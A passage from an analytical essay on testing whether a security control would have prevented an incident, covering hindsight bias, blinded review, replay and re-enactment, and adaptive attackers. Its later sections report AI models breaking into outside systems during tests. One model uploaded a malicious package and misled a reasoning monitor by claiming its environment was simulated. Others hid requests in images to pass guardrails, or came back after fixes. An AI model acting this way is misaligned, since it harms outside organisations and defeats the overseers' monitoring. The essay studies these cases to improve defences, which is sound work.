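Johan Bergström of Lund University makes a similar case in a talk (transcript published by Adaptive Capacity Labs, a consultancy that helps software companies learn from incidents). He discusses the US investigation of Asiana Airlines flight 214, which crashed on landing in San Francisco in 2013. The investigators wrote that the crew did not abandon the landing until the aircraft was too low to climb away. Bergström objects that they were analysing "an imagined system in a parallel universe" and neglecting the real one, in which the pilots carried on because the aircraft seemed to be behaving as they expected.

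An explanation of an incident should describe the system that existed, but a claim that a control would have prevented the incident has to describe an imagined system, in which the company has that control. The mistake is to imagine other improvements without noticing, such as a mailbox that somebody reads at night. A careful reconstruction guards against this by recording the features of the real company that the imagined one has to keep.

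Counterfactuals can also concern organizations. Another Asiana conclusion that Bergström quotes is about the airline, which had tolerated an informal practice of leaving a cockpit guidance system on during visual approaches. Without that practice, the investigators wrote, a pilot would probably have switched the system off, which would have restored automatic speed control.

Dekker and Bergström hold that whatever people did must have made sense to them, or they would not have done it. This is a good rule for investigators because it keeps them looking for reasons. It is less convincing as a statement of fact. It is hard to imagine evidence against it, and it fits slips and lapses badly. Someone who forgets to install a software patch, for example, has not made a choice that seemed sensible at the time.

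More broadly, investigators' assumptions shape their results. Lundberg, Rollenhagen and Hollnagel (2009) compared eight manuals for accident investigators and summed up the problem as "what you look for is what you find". A team that searches the password theft for missing controls will find the missing login check, while a team that searches for excessive workload will find one engineer with too much to do. Dekker's method has the same problem, since people who look for reasons an action made sense will usually find some. Each team may be right about what it found, but neither has shown that changing it would have prevented the theft.

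### From "if only" to the remedy

Counterfactual thinking may also narrow the choice of remedy. *Choosing remedies after accidents* (Morris, Moore and Sim, 1999) reports experiments at Stanford on why organisations so often respond to accidents by correcting people rather than changing the working environment. After completing an "if only" thought about the accident, many participants chose remedies aimed at people, even in a field where such remedies otherwise had little appeal. Morris and colleagues explain that "if only" thoughts tend to settle on human actions, and people keep this focus when they decide what to fix. After the theft, "if only the engineer had opened the mailbox" leads naturally to a reminder to read alarms, when the company might do better to stop the backup from setting them off.

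Reading someone else's counterfactuals may do less harm than producing them. In a master's thesis at Lund, *Counterfactuals and their implications*, van Rooij (2024) gave participants an aviation accident report either with or without statements about what would have prevented the accident. The statements had no statistically significant effect on how participants judged the operator or on how far they accepted explanations based on the whole system. This does not contradict the Stanford result, because van Rooij's participants read counterfactuals without having to produce any or choose a remedy. A small effect is also still possible. Together, the two studies suggest more concern about the person who writes the review than about its readers. The writer can reduce the risk by listing possible changes to equipment, staffing and procedures before settling on one counterfactual.

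Software companies adopted many of these ideas in blameless reviews. In 2012 John Allspaw, then at Etsy, described reviews in which the engineers involved in a failure explain in detail what they did, saw, expected and assumed, without fear of punishment. Allspaw drew on Dekker's work and later founded Adaptive Capacity Labs with Richard Cook and David Woods, two of the researchers behind the distinction between available and observable data.

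Blameless reviews should produce better timelines, because engineers have less reason to hide what they did. They do not remove hindsight bias, since everyone still knows how the incident ended. They also commonly finish with a list of changes meant to prevent a repeat. Each item is a prevention claim, even if it isn't written as one, and needs the same scrutiny as a claim in a review that assigns blame.

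### The reply from accident prevention

Investigators have to recommend something, and to do that they need some idea of what would have gone differently. Hopkins (2023) argues this in *Leveson and Dekker on Reason*, in defence of the psychologist James Reason. In Reason's "Swiss cheese" model, an organisation's defences are like slices of cheese with holes in them, and an accident happens when the holes line up.

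Hopkins distinguishes a *sufficient* cause, which guarantees the result, from a *necessary* or "but-for" cause, without which the result would not have happened. Dekker argued in a later book that the past does not fully determine the future, which casts doubt on looking for causes after an accident. Hopkins answers that this would matter only if investigators were looking for sufficient causes, whereas they need necessary ones to prevent accidents. Every accident has endlessly many necessary causes, such as the injured worker coming to work that day, so investigators should pick those that somebody can control.

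Other methods use the same test. In Peter Ladkin's Why-Because Analysis, an investigator draws an accident as a graph of events and conditions, and links two of them only if the later one would not have happened without the earlier one. A ban on counterfactuals would rule out such methods along with the careless "should have" statements that Dekker and Bergström object to.

Hopkins accepts that hindsight distorts judgments of blame, especially in negligence cases. But when the aim is to prevent accidents, he writes, "hindsight is a virtue, not a vice", because it shows investigators things that the people involved did not know. He is partly right, since the investigators of the password theft did learn of a route that nobody at the company had considered. But they also have to decide whether closing that route is worth the cost and how often the fix would work. In the flood experiment, students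 had to judge whether a precaution was worth its cost, and those who knew of the flood favoured it more than twice as often, so knowing the outcome still affects judgments when the aim is prevention.

The but-for test can also mislead when there is more than one route to the harm. Suppose the thief could have reached the database with the stolen password or through an unpatched server, and would have used whichever was open. Closing both routes would have prevented the theft, but closing only one would not. A reviewer who applied the test to each gap separately would wrongly conclude that neither mattered. Reviewers should test controls in combination as well as one at a time.

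Hopkins also writes that an accident would not have happened had any one barrier worked as intended. That is reasonable for a fixed sequence of mechanical failures, but a thief who finds one gap closed can look for another. Saying that a barrier "worked as intended" also assumes that conditions R, D and A were met, which anyone claiming that a control would have prevented an incident has to show.

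The two sides disagree less than their language suggests. Dekker accepted in 2002 that counterfactual reasoning "may be a fruitful exercise" for finding countermeasures, and Hopkins wants investigators to understand why people acted as they did. A reviewer can draw on both by first reconstructing how alarms, workloads and exemptions really operated, then asking whether the control would have prevented the incident under those conditions.

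### Telling people about the bias does little

The flood experiment included a third group of 25 students, who heard the trial with extra instructions. The judge reminded them that "hindsight vision is always 20/20" and asked them to think of all the ways events might have gone differently. The city's lawyer asked them to picture an operator sitting in a booth all winter with nothing to do. Fourteen of the students (56 percent) still held the city liable, almost the same share as without the instructions.

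On its own, this result is weak evidence, because a study with groups of that size could have missed a reduction of more than 20 points. But it agrees with Fischhoff's experiments and with other work that Kamin and Rachlinski review. Researchers had tried urging people to work harder at the task, making it more personally relevant and rewarding unbiased answers, but none of these reduced the bias.

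Making people write down reasons for other outcomes has worked better. Arkes, Faust and colleagues (1988) gave neuropsychologists a patient's symptoms and three possible diagnoses, including alcohol withdrawal and Alzheimer's disease, and told some of them which was correct. Those who had to give a reason why each diagnosis might be true showed less hindsight bias, but still showed some. Kamin and Rachlinski suspect their own instructions failed because the judge only asked the students to think about alternatives, not to state any.

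Roese and Vohs call this technique "consistently effective" but advise stopping at two or three alternatives. When people struggle to think of a fourth, they may conclude from the difficulty that the known outcome was inevitable. The claim of consistent effectiveness is hard to reconcile with Guilbault and colleagues' finding that hindsight bias was, on average, no smaller in studies that tried to reduce it. That average covers many techniques, including some that don't work, so it doesn't refute the successful experiments, but it suggests that the benefit will be modest.

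Experience does not reliably protect reviewers from hindsight bias. The two meta-analyses reached different conclusions about whether experts show less of it. Roese and Vohs think it depends on whether people get frequent, clear feedback on their judgments, as weather forecasters do and judges do not. Incident reviewers are like judges in this respect, because they rarely learn whether a control they recommended would have worked.

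Hindsight bias also grows with time. Roese and Vohs suggest that judgments may be most accurate a few hours after an event, once emotions have settled but before memory has reduced the details to a simple story. Few organisations could finish a review that quickly, but before comparing notes, the people involved could each write down what they had known and expected.

A more drastic remedy is to hide the outcome from the people who judge. Kamin and Rachlinski discuss a proposal by the legal scholars Wexler and Schopp to split negligence trials, so that jurors decide whether the defendant took reasonable care before they learn what happened. They think this may be the only way to remove the bias completely. But in practice, jurors would guess that something had gone wrong, because otherwise there would be no trial. Radiologists have found a way around this problem.

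### What radiologists see on old images

Interval cancers are breast cancers diagnosed between two screening appointments, after a radiologist read the woman's mammogram (an X-ray of the breast) as clear. To find out how many of them the screening radiologists could have caught, other radiologists re-examine the old images. These reviewers know that a cancer followed in an informed review, but not in a blinded one. To stop blinded reviewers from guessing that a cancer followed, the organisers can mix in images from healthy women.

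*Influence of review design on percentages of missed interval breast cancers* (2005) compared these methods on 231 interval cancers from Norway's screening programme. Six radiologists with 9 to 34 years of experience took part. For the blinded reviews, the organisers mixed in images from a pool of 117 cancers that screening had caught and 373 normal cases.

| How the radiologists reviewed the images | Interval cancers classed as missed |
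|---|---|
| Blinded, one reader at a time | 46 (19.9%) |
| Blinded, in pairs | 54 (23.4%) |
| Informed, one reader at a time | 83 (35.9%) |
| Informed, by consensus | 78 (33.8%) |

For single readers, the informed review produced 1.8 times as many "missed" cancers as the blinded one. If a hospital had used the informed figure to estimate how many of these cancers a more careful reading would have caught, blinded review would have cut that estimate by nearly half.

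The definition of "missed" mattered even more. When the researchers counted a cancer as missed only if at least four of the six radiologists rated the image "probably benign" or more suspicious, the share was 16.8 percent. When at least four had to rate it "probably malignant" or worse, the share fell to 1.3 percent, or 3 cancers. A claim that somebody "would have noticed" an attack has the same weakness, because people notice something odd in a login record much more often than they find it alarming enough to lock an account.

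An earlier American study found a larger difference. Harvey et al. (1993), in *Previous Mammograms in Patients with Impalpable Breast-Carcinoma*, looked at the earlier mammograms of 73 patients whose tumours were too small to feel. Blinded reviewers saw evidence of cancer in 30 patients (41 percent). Reviewers who had the later image beside them, which showed the cancer, saw evidence in 25 of the remaining 43. If they also saw everything the blinded reviewers saw, their total was 55 of 73 (75 percent). Most of the extra findings were asymmetric densities, areas where one breast looks denser than the other. Harvey et al. conclude that missing such findings may not be a real error and is not necessarily negligent.

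Two in five of these patients had signs of cancer that a radiologist could see without knowing what came later, so hindsight does not explain everything. A blinded review can therefore support a prevention claim as well as weaken it.

Information other than the outcome can also sway a reader. The University of Washington's *Interpreting mammograms* (1996) describes an experiment in which ten radiologists reread some mammograms with a deliberately false medical history attached. For each case, an average of four of the ten changed their diagnosis, but only one in ten changed a recommendation on whether to take a tissue sample. The researchers advised radiologists to look at the image and reach a preliminary conclusion before reading the history. Similarly, an incident reviewer whose instructions begin "we believe this account was compromised" learns what others believe before examining the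 evidence.

Even a blinded reader in a study may be more alert than a radiologist on an ordinary working day. *A blind review and an informed review of interval breast cancer cases* describes a Dutch study that addressed this by mixing the old mammograms of 92 patients into the daily screening work of radiologists from two other units. These radiologists faced the same time pressure as the original readers and a similarly long run of normal images.

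### A procedure for blinded incident review

The same approach works for any control that depends on a person's judgment, including an automated alert that someone has to read and act on. For example, if the reviewer of the password theft claims that an analyst reading the login records would have locked the account in time, the company can use this approach to test the claim.

1. Somebody who will not take part in the judging fixes an information cut-off, such as ten minutes after the login, and removes everything that the company learned later. The extract keeps what an analyst would have had at that moment, including the backlog of other alarms.
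2. The same person picks, say, 19 ordinary logins at random from similar accounts and hours, and cuts each record off at the same point. All 20 need the same length and format, because an incident file that is longer or more neatly prepared gives itself away.
3. Analysts who do not know about the theft judge each record separately and under realistic time limits. They state what they would do (nothing, make a phone call or lock the account) as well as how suspicious they find it.
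4. They commit their answers to writing before anyone tells them which record came from the theft. Only then do they review the incident with full knowledge.

Suppose eight of ten people who know about the theft say they would have locked the account, but only three of ten blinded analysts lock it. The blinded result puts the probability of a lock at about 30 percent instead of 80, though with only ten analysts the true figure could be anywhere from about 7 to 65 percent. If the analysts also lock one in ten of the harmless accounts whose records they review, some of the three may have locked the thief's account by luck, and the company has to decide whether it could accept that many mistaken locks.

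The informed review at the end is still worth doing. *Influence of review design on percentages of missed interval breast cancers* recommends using both kinds of review to encourage learning. Informed reviewers can find subtle signs that future analysts should look for, but nobody should assume that people at the time would have spotted them.

The company can review the managers' decision to postpone the login check in a similar way. It can give experienced managers from elsewhere the proposal as it stood six months before the breach, including the figures on locked-out sales staff, mixed in with other security proposals from the same period. If few of them would have paid for the check, the reviewer has little reason to assume that the company would have been running it.

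Famous incidents are harder to disguise. Changing names and dates helps, and the organisers can ask reviewers afterwards whether they recognised the case, then analyse the answers of those who did separately. They can also vary the ending. Hadjioannou, Lewis and colleagues (2022), in *A Qualitative Study Exploring the Role of Hindsight Bias*, gave groups of British doctors a psychiatric case based on a real homicide investigation. The case ended in a suicide, a homicide or no incident, depending on the group. An organisation that does this with its own reviewers can see how much their opinion of the same decisions depends on the ending.

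When everyone already knows what happened, the reviewer can fall back on writing down one way the thief could have succeeded despite the check and one way the night could have passed without a theft even though the check was missing.

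## Testing a control on the records of past incidents

A blinded review can show how often analysts would have acted on an alert, but it assumes that the alert went off. Engineers have three ways to find out whether a control would have responded to an incident. They can *map* the control on paper by listing the attacker's steps and marking the ones the control addresses. They can *replay* the incident by running the control over the stored records. Or they can *re-enact* it by running the system again on the same task with the control switched on, so that the system's behaviour can change.

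The methods cover different parts of the chain of conditions.

| Condition | Mapping | Replay | Re-enactment |
|---|---|---|---|
| R: the control was running | Assumed | Assumed | Assumed |
| D: it flagged or blocked the activity | Whether it could have | Whether it does on this recording | How often it does over many runs |
| A: someone acted in time, and the stop held | Nothing | How much time there was | Whether the stop holds, and how fast people react if they take part |
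| N: no other route led to the same harm | Nothing | Nothing | Which other routes the system tries in the test |

No test of the control can show whether the organisation would have been running it, because that depends on the costs and exemptions at the time.

### Mapping controls to an attacker's steps

In *Closing the Chain*, Hamer, Hines and colleagues (2025) mapped controls to three attacks that reached victims through software they trusted. The attacks involved SolarWinds; Log4j, a widely used logging program with a flaw that attackers exploited from late 2021; and XZ Utils, a compression tool in which someone planted a backdoor in 2024 after spending more than two years winning the maintainer's trust. The researchers extracted 529 attacker actions from 106 reports and matched them to 114 techniques, mostly from MITRE ATT&CK, a standard catalogue of attack methods. They then identified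 which of 73 recommended security tasks counter each technique.

That last step involves a lot of judgment. The researchers gathered suggestions in four ways, including links between existing catalogues, a language model's answers and advice in the incident reports. This produced 4,366 pairs of technique and task, but only 235 came up in at least three of the four. A stricter or looser rule would have matched techniques to tasks differently.

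Hamer and colleagues ranked tasks by multiplying the number of attacks each applies to by the number of techniques it counters. Role-based access control, which limits people to the access their job requires, came first with 90 points because it counters 30 techniques and applies to all three attacks. Boundary protection, which includes firewalls, came third with 75. A firewall that stopped a technique one time in ten would score the same as one that always stopped it. *Closing the Chain* leaves to future research how effective the tasks are and what other techniques the attackers could have used.

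Mapping is better at finding gaps. All ten security frameworks that the researchers compared lacked the same three useful tasks, including using scanning tools to spot unusual behaviour in the systems where developers write, build and test software. If no control addresses a step, nobody can claim that the existing controls would have interrupted the attack there, and even if a control does address it, the claim still needs a test.

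### Replaying the records

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (July 2026) describes how Claude models broke into the systems of three outside organisations during tests of the models' hacking skills. The models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet.

In September 2026, Anthropic reported how several of its monitors performed on the records of these incidents. New monitors that can block an action as it happens caught the behaviour reliably. The cyberattack filters in the released model Claude Fable 5 would have blocked all three incidents, and a different set, which checks autonomous actions in products such as Claude Code, would have blocked two. Another group of monitors, which read a model's written reasoning afterwards, missed one incident, in which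 Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository for Python software, while repeatedly writing that its surroundings were simulated. The monitor accepted this reasoning and concluded that the harm was not real.

The monitor missed this incident, even though on paper a monitor for reckless behaviour covers it. Only a replay revealed that the model's own account of events could mislead the monitor.

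A replay is no longer useful evidence after the point where the control would have intervened, because the rest of the record shows what happened without the control. Mythos 5 first tried to pay for a phone number so that it could register the email address it needed. When that failed, it found a free email service that PyPI had not blocked. Someone who replayed a payment filter over the early part of the record could have concluded that the filter would have stopped the upload, but the payments failed anyway and the upload still went ahead. The same limit applies to OpenAI's replay of its monitors after the Hugging Face intrusion.

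### Re-enacting the incident

Incidents caused by AI systems are easier to re-enact than those caused by people. To re-enact a password theft, a company would have to hire testers to play the thief. With an AI system, engineers can restart the model from a saved point in the record and watch what it does under changed conditions.

Anthropic restarted the models involved in its incidents many times. One of them, an internal research model, had stopped its attack when it identified the target as real. After being restarted, it continued the attack in most runs, so the original stop may have been luck. A replay would have used only the recorded run, in which the model stopped.

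Some restarts came close to testing a control. None of the original instructions had said which systems were off limits. When Anthropic added clues that the attack was unauthorised, Claude Opus 4.7 went ahead with it much less often, which supports the idea that clearer rules about permitted targets would have helped with that model. Stronger hints that the internet was real made little difference to Mythos 5, which stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

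Anthropic also built a simulated version of the Mythos 5 incident. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in about 80 percent of runs, compared with about 30 percent for two newer models. Engineers can compare runs of a single model with and without a control in the same way. If a control had produced those two rates, then by the lower limit that Tian and Pearl derived, it would have averted at least 62.5 percent (1 − 30/80) of the harmful runs. A re-enactment without a comparison group can't support such a figure, because some runs end harmlessly even without the control.

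The newer models took harmful actions only after correctly stating that their environment was simulated, so Anthropic is cautious about how far the results apply to real systems. Re-enacting an incident lets behaviour change, but it also lets an AI model notice that it is in a test. A run in which the control is new to the attacker shows little about an attacker who has studied it, so adaptive testing is needed.

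### Controls fitted to the incident

After the password theft, an engineer might write a rule that flags any sales account that logs in from a new laptop after midnight and then downloads more than a gigabyte. The rule is bound to catch the theft when tested on its records, but it would miss a thief who logged in at noon or copied the database in small pieces. A fair test needs a *held-out incident*, one that was not used to design or tune the control.

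*When Errors Become Narratives* (Wu, 2026) compares checks written before and after incidents in one AI agent system, a personal assistant that runs about 40 scheduled jobs and sends the results to its owner by chat. For 15 incidents, Wu asked whether the existing checks could have caught the problem and whether the checks added afterwards would block the same kind of problem in future. The existing checks would have fully prevented none of the incidents and given partial warning of two. The added checks would block 13 of the 15 (87 percent) from recurring, counting any block that was at least half effective. In 12 cases, the existing checks had failed because nobody had thought to check the relevant aspect of the system.

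Both headline figures need discounting. Wu included only failures that had gone on for a while with every automatic indicator still showing green. This excluded any problem that the existing checks caught at once, so their catch rate was almost certain to be near zero. The 87 percent comes from testing the new checks on the same incidents that prompted them. The judges were Wu, who owns and runs the system, and an AI assistant that had helped build the checks. Both figures come from only one system, observed for eight weeks.

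Wu's other observations are better evidence of how well the lessons carried over. Two days after Wu fixed a missing line of code in one place, an automated tool made the same mistake in eight others. Silent failures appeared at a roughly constant rate throughout the study, each time in a new form. But when Wu turned a lesson into an automatic scan of all the code, Wu recorded no repeat of that problem. Wu concludes that such checks stop repeats but do not predict new kinds of failure.

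Checks can also be fitted to a test that looks independent. Wu later tested the checks by breaking the system on purpose in 16 ways. They missed some on the first run, so Wu added more checks and ran the test again, and this time they caught all 16. The perfect score therefore partly measures how well the added checks fit the test.

### Information from after the incident

A replay also misleads if the control uses information that nobody had at the time. An antivirus program with today's list of known malware would recognise the infected Orion update at once, but no defender had that list during the SolarWinds intrusions.

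Researchers have long known of this problem in malware detection. Arp, Quiring and colleagues (2020), in *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security*, looked for ten common mistakes in 30 papers from leading security conferences and found at least three in every paper. One of the ten is *data snooping*, which means training a detector with data that would not be available in practice. For example, researchers may experiment on the test data before the final test, mix data from the past and the future, or clean up the data using facts that emerged later. A related mistake is to choose the alarm threshold using the test data. In an incident review, that would mean lowering the threshold until the alarm goes off for the known attack.

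*TESSERACT* (Pendlebury, Pierazzi and colleagues, 2018) measured how ignoring dates affects the scores of two programs that detect malicious Android apps. The test data were 129,728 apps from 2014 to 2016, about 10 percent of them malicious. The F1 score runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of malicious apps that a program catches with the share of its alarms that are correct.

| How the researchers divided the apps | First program | Second program |
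|---|---|---|
| At random, ignoring dates | 0.91 | 0.83 |
| Training on 2014, testing on 2015 and 2016 | 0.58 | 0.32 |

Malware comes in families of similar variants. A random split usually puts a relative of each malicious test app into the training data, whereas a detector in real use encounters new families that have no members in its training data. Retraining on newer data does not fully solve this problem. *TESSERACT* (2024), an extended version of the work, reports that detectors may still perform unevenly over time.

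Pendlebury and colleagues found another problem in data sets whose harmless and malicious apps came from different periods. A program could tell the two groups apart by age, for instance by whether an app used a recent Android function, rather than by malicious behavior. An AI company that tests a monitor on incident transcripts from January and ordinary ones from June could make the same mistake, because the monitor might be detecting a change of model version rather than signs of an incident.

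Controls that learn from experience need extra care, because their memory may include records from after the incident. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Historical Corpus Is Not a Historical System*, studied search systems that use earlier queries to rank new results. They kept the documents and ranking rule fixed and changed only whether the memory could include queries made after the one being tested. Including later queries raised the share of relevant items that appeared in the top 100 results by 2.6 to 5.2 percentage points.

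This memory made the searches worse. When it contained only earlier queries, the share of relevant items found was 6.6 to 14.4 percentage points lower than with no memory. Including later queries made that loss look 33 to 48 percent smaller, so an engineer who saw only that test would have had less reason to remove the harmful memory. Zhou and colleagues also simulated a memory that helped, and including later queries exaggerated its benefit. These effect sizes apply to search systems, not security monitors, but tests of a monitor that adapts to past traffic could have the same flaw.

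A monitor built on a language model may also have learned about a famous incident during training, even if it is given only documents from before the incident. Dong, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *The Revision Is the Evidence*, built a system that audits mobile-phone standards using only the versions that were public on a chosen date. In a retrospective check, it recovered 12 of 14 weaknesses that other researchers had already confirmed in commercial networks. The documents were correctly dated, but the training data of the language model that wrote the audits could still have included those weaknesses.

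### How much of the result belongs to the control

Investigators who have worked out what an attacker's disguised message meant can easily test the control on the plain version by mistake. *0%, 45%, or 99%* (Zhang, Guan and colleagues, 2026) shows how much this matters for a *guardrail*, a separate program that checks requests before they reach an AI model. Both the guardrail and the model can refuse a harmful request, and published results usually credit the guardrail with all the refusals. A request that the guardrail blocks never reaches the model, so the researchers could count each one's refusals separately. They tested one text-reading guardrail with two models, using 100 harmful requests in each test.

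| What the guardrail read | Guardrail blocks | Model refusals | Guardrail's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| A harmless placeholder, with the request hidden in an image | 0 | All refusals | 0% |
| The disguised request, as the attacker sent it | 28–30 | 34–44 | 41–45% |
| The plain request behind the disguise | 98 | About 1 | 99% |

The 99 percent figure depends on information that no deployed guardrail would have. The mistake is easy to make without noticing because the code the researchers examined uses the same field for what the attacker sent and what the attacker meant. Another defence seemed to reduce the rate of successful attacks by up to 63 percentage points when it received the plain request. When it received the disguised version, the reduction was 3 points and not statistically significant.

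The image test also shows how condition R can fail while a control is switched on. The guardrail passed every image request, harmful or harmless, because it could not inspect the channel that the attacker used. A diagram of the system would still show the guardrail in front of the model.

Even when measured correctly, the share of requests refused can overstate how much harm a guardrail prevented, because the model might have refused some of them anyway. If a guardrail blocks 98 requests and the model would have refused 90 of them without it, installing the guardrail stops at most eight successful attacks. Measuring its effect requires a comparison test with no guardrail. On the model Pixtral 12B, harmful requests in images succeeded 60 percent of the time without a guardrail, 59 and 61 percent of the time with two text-only guardrails, and 2 percent of the time with one that could read images.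 Replaying a single incident cannot provide this comparison, because it contains only an attack that got past the existing defences.

### Incidents that nobody found

An organisation can test a control only on the incidents it knows about. Anthropic's July review covered about 141,000 transcripts of test sessions in which the company believed Claude could have reached the internet, and it found three incidents. The company had used an AI-driven search to find the transcripts, but the search missed a set from other sessions with internet access. Staff noticed the gap in August while gathering material for METR, an independent evaluator of AI systems. The missed transcripts included a fourth incident, from January 2026, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had broken into outside systems.

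Anthropic then widened its search to about 481 million transcripts. A first scan for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, picked out 9.2 million, which Claude reviewed. The search found the four known incidents again and no others of similar or worse severity. Raftari (2026), in *From Reactive Containment to Proactive Assurance*, argues that a clean review is weak evidence unless the organisation can show that its records were complete and its search sensitive enough. Anthropic's wider search has much better coverage, but its sensitivity is harder to judge because the four incidents it found were ones Anthropic had already found.

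The way people find incidents can favour particular controls. If investigators search for web addresses, a monitor that looks for web addresses will do well on the incidents they find. They will miss incidents that left no web address, so those won't count against the search or the monitor. Selection can also make an existing control look worse than it is, because the attacks it stopped never became incidents, which partly explains Wu's figure of zero.

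### False alarms

A control that flags everything will catch every incident, so a test on incident records means little without the *false-alarm rate*, the share of harmless activity that the control flags.

Suppose that an AI company runs a million tasks, of which 50 go badly wrong. A monitor catches 95 percent of the bad runs and flags 0.5 percent of the rest:

- Real alarms: 0.95 × 50 = 47.5
- False alarms: 0.005 × 999,950 ≈ 5,000
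- Share of alarms that are real: 47.5 / 5,047 ≈ 0.9 percent

Checking every alarm would take about 840 hours at ten minutes each. The staff might well start to ignore them, as the engineer in the password theft had good reason to ignore the shared mailbox. The probability of a timely response (A) would then fall sharply. The false-alarm rate would have to be about a hundred times lower for half of the alarms to be real.

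A file made up mostly of incidents hides this problem. When Pendlebury and colleagues kept the dates in order but made 90 percent of the apps malicious in both training and testing, the two Android programs scored 0.94 and 0.96, instead of 0.58 and 0.32. Arp and colleagues likewise warn that some common performance measures look excellent when attacks are rare, even though most alarms are false.

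A second filter can make a noisy monitor usable. If another check kept 95 percent of the real alarms and only 2 percent of the false ones, about 45 real and 100 false alarms would remain, so nearly a third of those left would be genuine. Anthropic's two-stage search works this way. The calculation assumes that the two filters make unrelated mistakes, which might not hold if both read the same misleading reasoning from a model.

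### How much a perfect score proves

Serious incidents are rare, so most tests use only a few of them. Suppose that a control catches all of *n* held-out incidents. If its true miss rate is *m*, the probability of such a perfect score is (1 − *m*)ⁿ. The highest miss rate that is still compatible with the result at 95 percent confidence is the one that makes this probability 5 percent:

*m* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

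| Result | Highest miss rate at 95 percent confidence |
|---|---|
| 3 of 3 caught | 63% |
| 4 of 4 caught | 53% |
| 15 of 15 caught | 18% |
| 59 of 59 caught | 5% |

A control that caught four out of four could therefore still miss about half of all such incidents.

Even these limits hold only if the incidents are independent and representative of those the control will face. Anthropic's four incidents consisted of seven runs, because Claude Opus 4.7 attacked the same target in four runs of the same test. Counting a control's success on all seven runs as seven independent results would lower the limit from 53 to 35 percent without adding much evidence. The same outside partner had also built all the tests, so even the four incidents may have had more in common than four chosen at random would. The formula is uninformative for a control that engineers fitted to the incidents, because such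 a control was certain to succeed on all of them.

### The order of work

Most of these errors are easier to avoid beforehand than to correct afterwards, so the order of the steps matters.

1. **Freeze the control.** Engineers fix its version, settings and alarm threshold before they look at the test incidents. They also imitate an attack to confirm that the control works. Wu discovered 67 checks that had run no code for months and so had passed everything. If the engineers later change the control in response to a result, the incidents behind that change no longer count as held out.
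2. **Date every input.** Each list, memory and model that the control uses needs a record of when its contents became available. Zhou and colleagues point out that engineers may rebuild a memory years later, as long as every entry in it predates the moment they are testing. If later information has got in, they should rebuild the memory from the original log and repeat the test, since deleting the affected results could leave an unrepresentative sample. For a language model, the relevant date is the end of its training data.
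3. **List all eligible incidents.** The company writes down a rule, such as "every unauthorised copy of customer data in the past three years", and applies it before running the control. It records how it searched and which records it could not search. Incidents that helped to shape the control go on a separate list.
4. **Run the control on ordinary records too.** These should come from the same period and the same systems as the incidents, in realistic proportions. The number of alarms per day then shows whether the staff could deal with them.
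5. **Report the misses.** A reviewer should give the number of incidents caught out of the whole list, with the reason for each miss. A control that catches 9 of 12 looks worse than one that catches 4 of 4, but the highest miss rate compatible with either result is about 53 percent, and the three misses show the engineers what to fix.

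## Allowing for an attacker who changes course

A control could catch every incident on a held-out list and still prevent little harm, because real attackers can respond to it by switching to another route. Replaying stored records can't show whether they would, so it doesn't test the last condition in the chain, that no other route led to the same harm (N). How much this matters depends on the kind of hazard.

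Physical hazards don't adapt to controls. A tumour doesn't move because a second radiologist reads the mammogram, and river ice doesn't change course towards a bridge with no operator. For such hazards, N depends only on whether some other cause would have done the same damage, so a replay comes close to showing what would have happened. The people around the hazard may still change their behaviour, for instance by inspecting a bridge less often once it has a sensor.

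Careless and opportunistic people respond somewhat to a control. An employee who forgets to install a patch isn't trying to defeat one. A thief with 500 stolen passwords, each for a different company, loses almost nothing by skipping the one that also needs a phone code. The code then protects that company, but the thief may rob another. A claim that the code would have prevented the theft can therefore be true for that company's customers even if it is false for customers in general.

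Attackers with a specific goal adapt most to a new control. A spy who wants this particular database will respond to the phone code by looking for the next easiest way in. AI agents pursuing a task adapt in the same way, even if they aren't trying to harm anyone. Claude Mythos 5 found a free email service when its attempts to pay for a phone number failed, and OpenAI's agents came back after the company's first repairs during the Hugging Face incident.

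A *static test* uses a fixed set of attacks chosen without regard to the control. An *adaptive attacker* is a person or an AI system that knows about the control, or runs into it, and changes course. A replay is a static test, usually with very few attacks.

### Retests of defences for image recognition

Machine-learning researchers learned how much the two kinds of test can differ from a long series of broken defences. Most of the early work concerned *adversarial examples*, images altered so slightly that people hardly notice, but enough that a program misclassifies them. Researchers measure a defence by the program's accuracy under attack, the share of images it still labels correctly when an attacker may alter each one within a set limit.

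*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) retested nine defences accepted at that year's ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference. All nine had been presented as able to resist an attacker with full access to the program. The paper's new attacks defeated six completely and one partly.

The remaining two defences held up. One was *adversarial training*, in which engineers attack the program while training it and teach it the right answers; it kept 47 percent accuracy. The other, a variant of it, kept 15 percent. Its developers had claimed 16 percent, and their figure was close because they had tested the defence with a strong attack.

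Researchers tested almost none of their new defences with adaptive attacks in 2017, a third in 2018 and nearly all in 2020. To check whether the newer defences were sound, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) retested 13 from leading conferences in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* and substantially reduced the accuracy of every one. The table gives some results from both retests.

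| Defence | Retested by | Accuracy claimed | Accuracy left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recoding pixel values, plus adversarial training | Athalye and colleagues | 80% | 30% |
| Cleaning images with a second program | Athalye and colleagues | 46% | 9% |
| Randomly resizing and padding images | Athalye and colleagues | 32.8% | 0% |
| Passing on only the strongest signals in each layer, plus adversarial training | Tramèr and colleagues | 50% | 0.16% |
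| Masking and rebuilding images, plus adversarial training | Tramèr and colleagues | 50% | 32% |
| A separate detector for each kind of object | Tramèr and colleagues | 55% | 37% |

Some of these defences kept part of their claimed benefit, but even those could leave a system worse off. The program that masked and rebuilt images had 32 percent accuracy left, while adversarial training without the masking achieved more than 40 percent. Recoding the pixels also gave worse results than adversarial training alone. In both cases, engineers who added the new defence to adversarial training would have weakened a system they thought they were improving.

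Many of the teams that proposed the defences had missed these weaknesses in their own adaptive tests because they reused an attack that had defeated an earlier defence without adjusting it to the new one. Tramèr and colleagues found that no single attack strategy would have worked against all 13 defences, and concluded that nobody can fully automate adaptive testing. The teams behind 12 of the defences accepted that the new attacks worked, and the team behind the other did not reply.

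Tramèr's team picked the defences to illustrate different ideas, so the failure of all 13 is not an estimate of how often defences fail in general. But the team chose them before knowing the results, and every defence had passed independent expert review. A reviewer who reads that a control "withstood adaptive attacks" should therefore ask which attacks were used and who adapted them.

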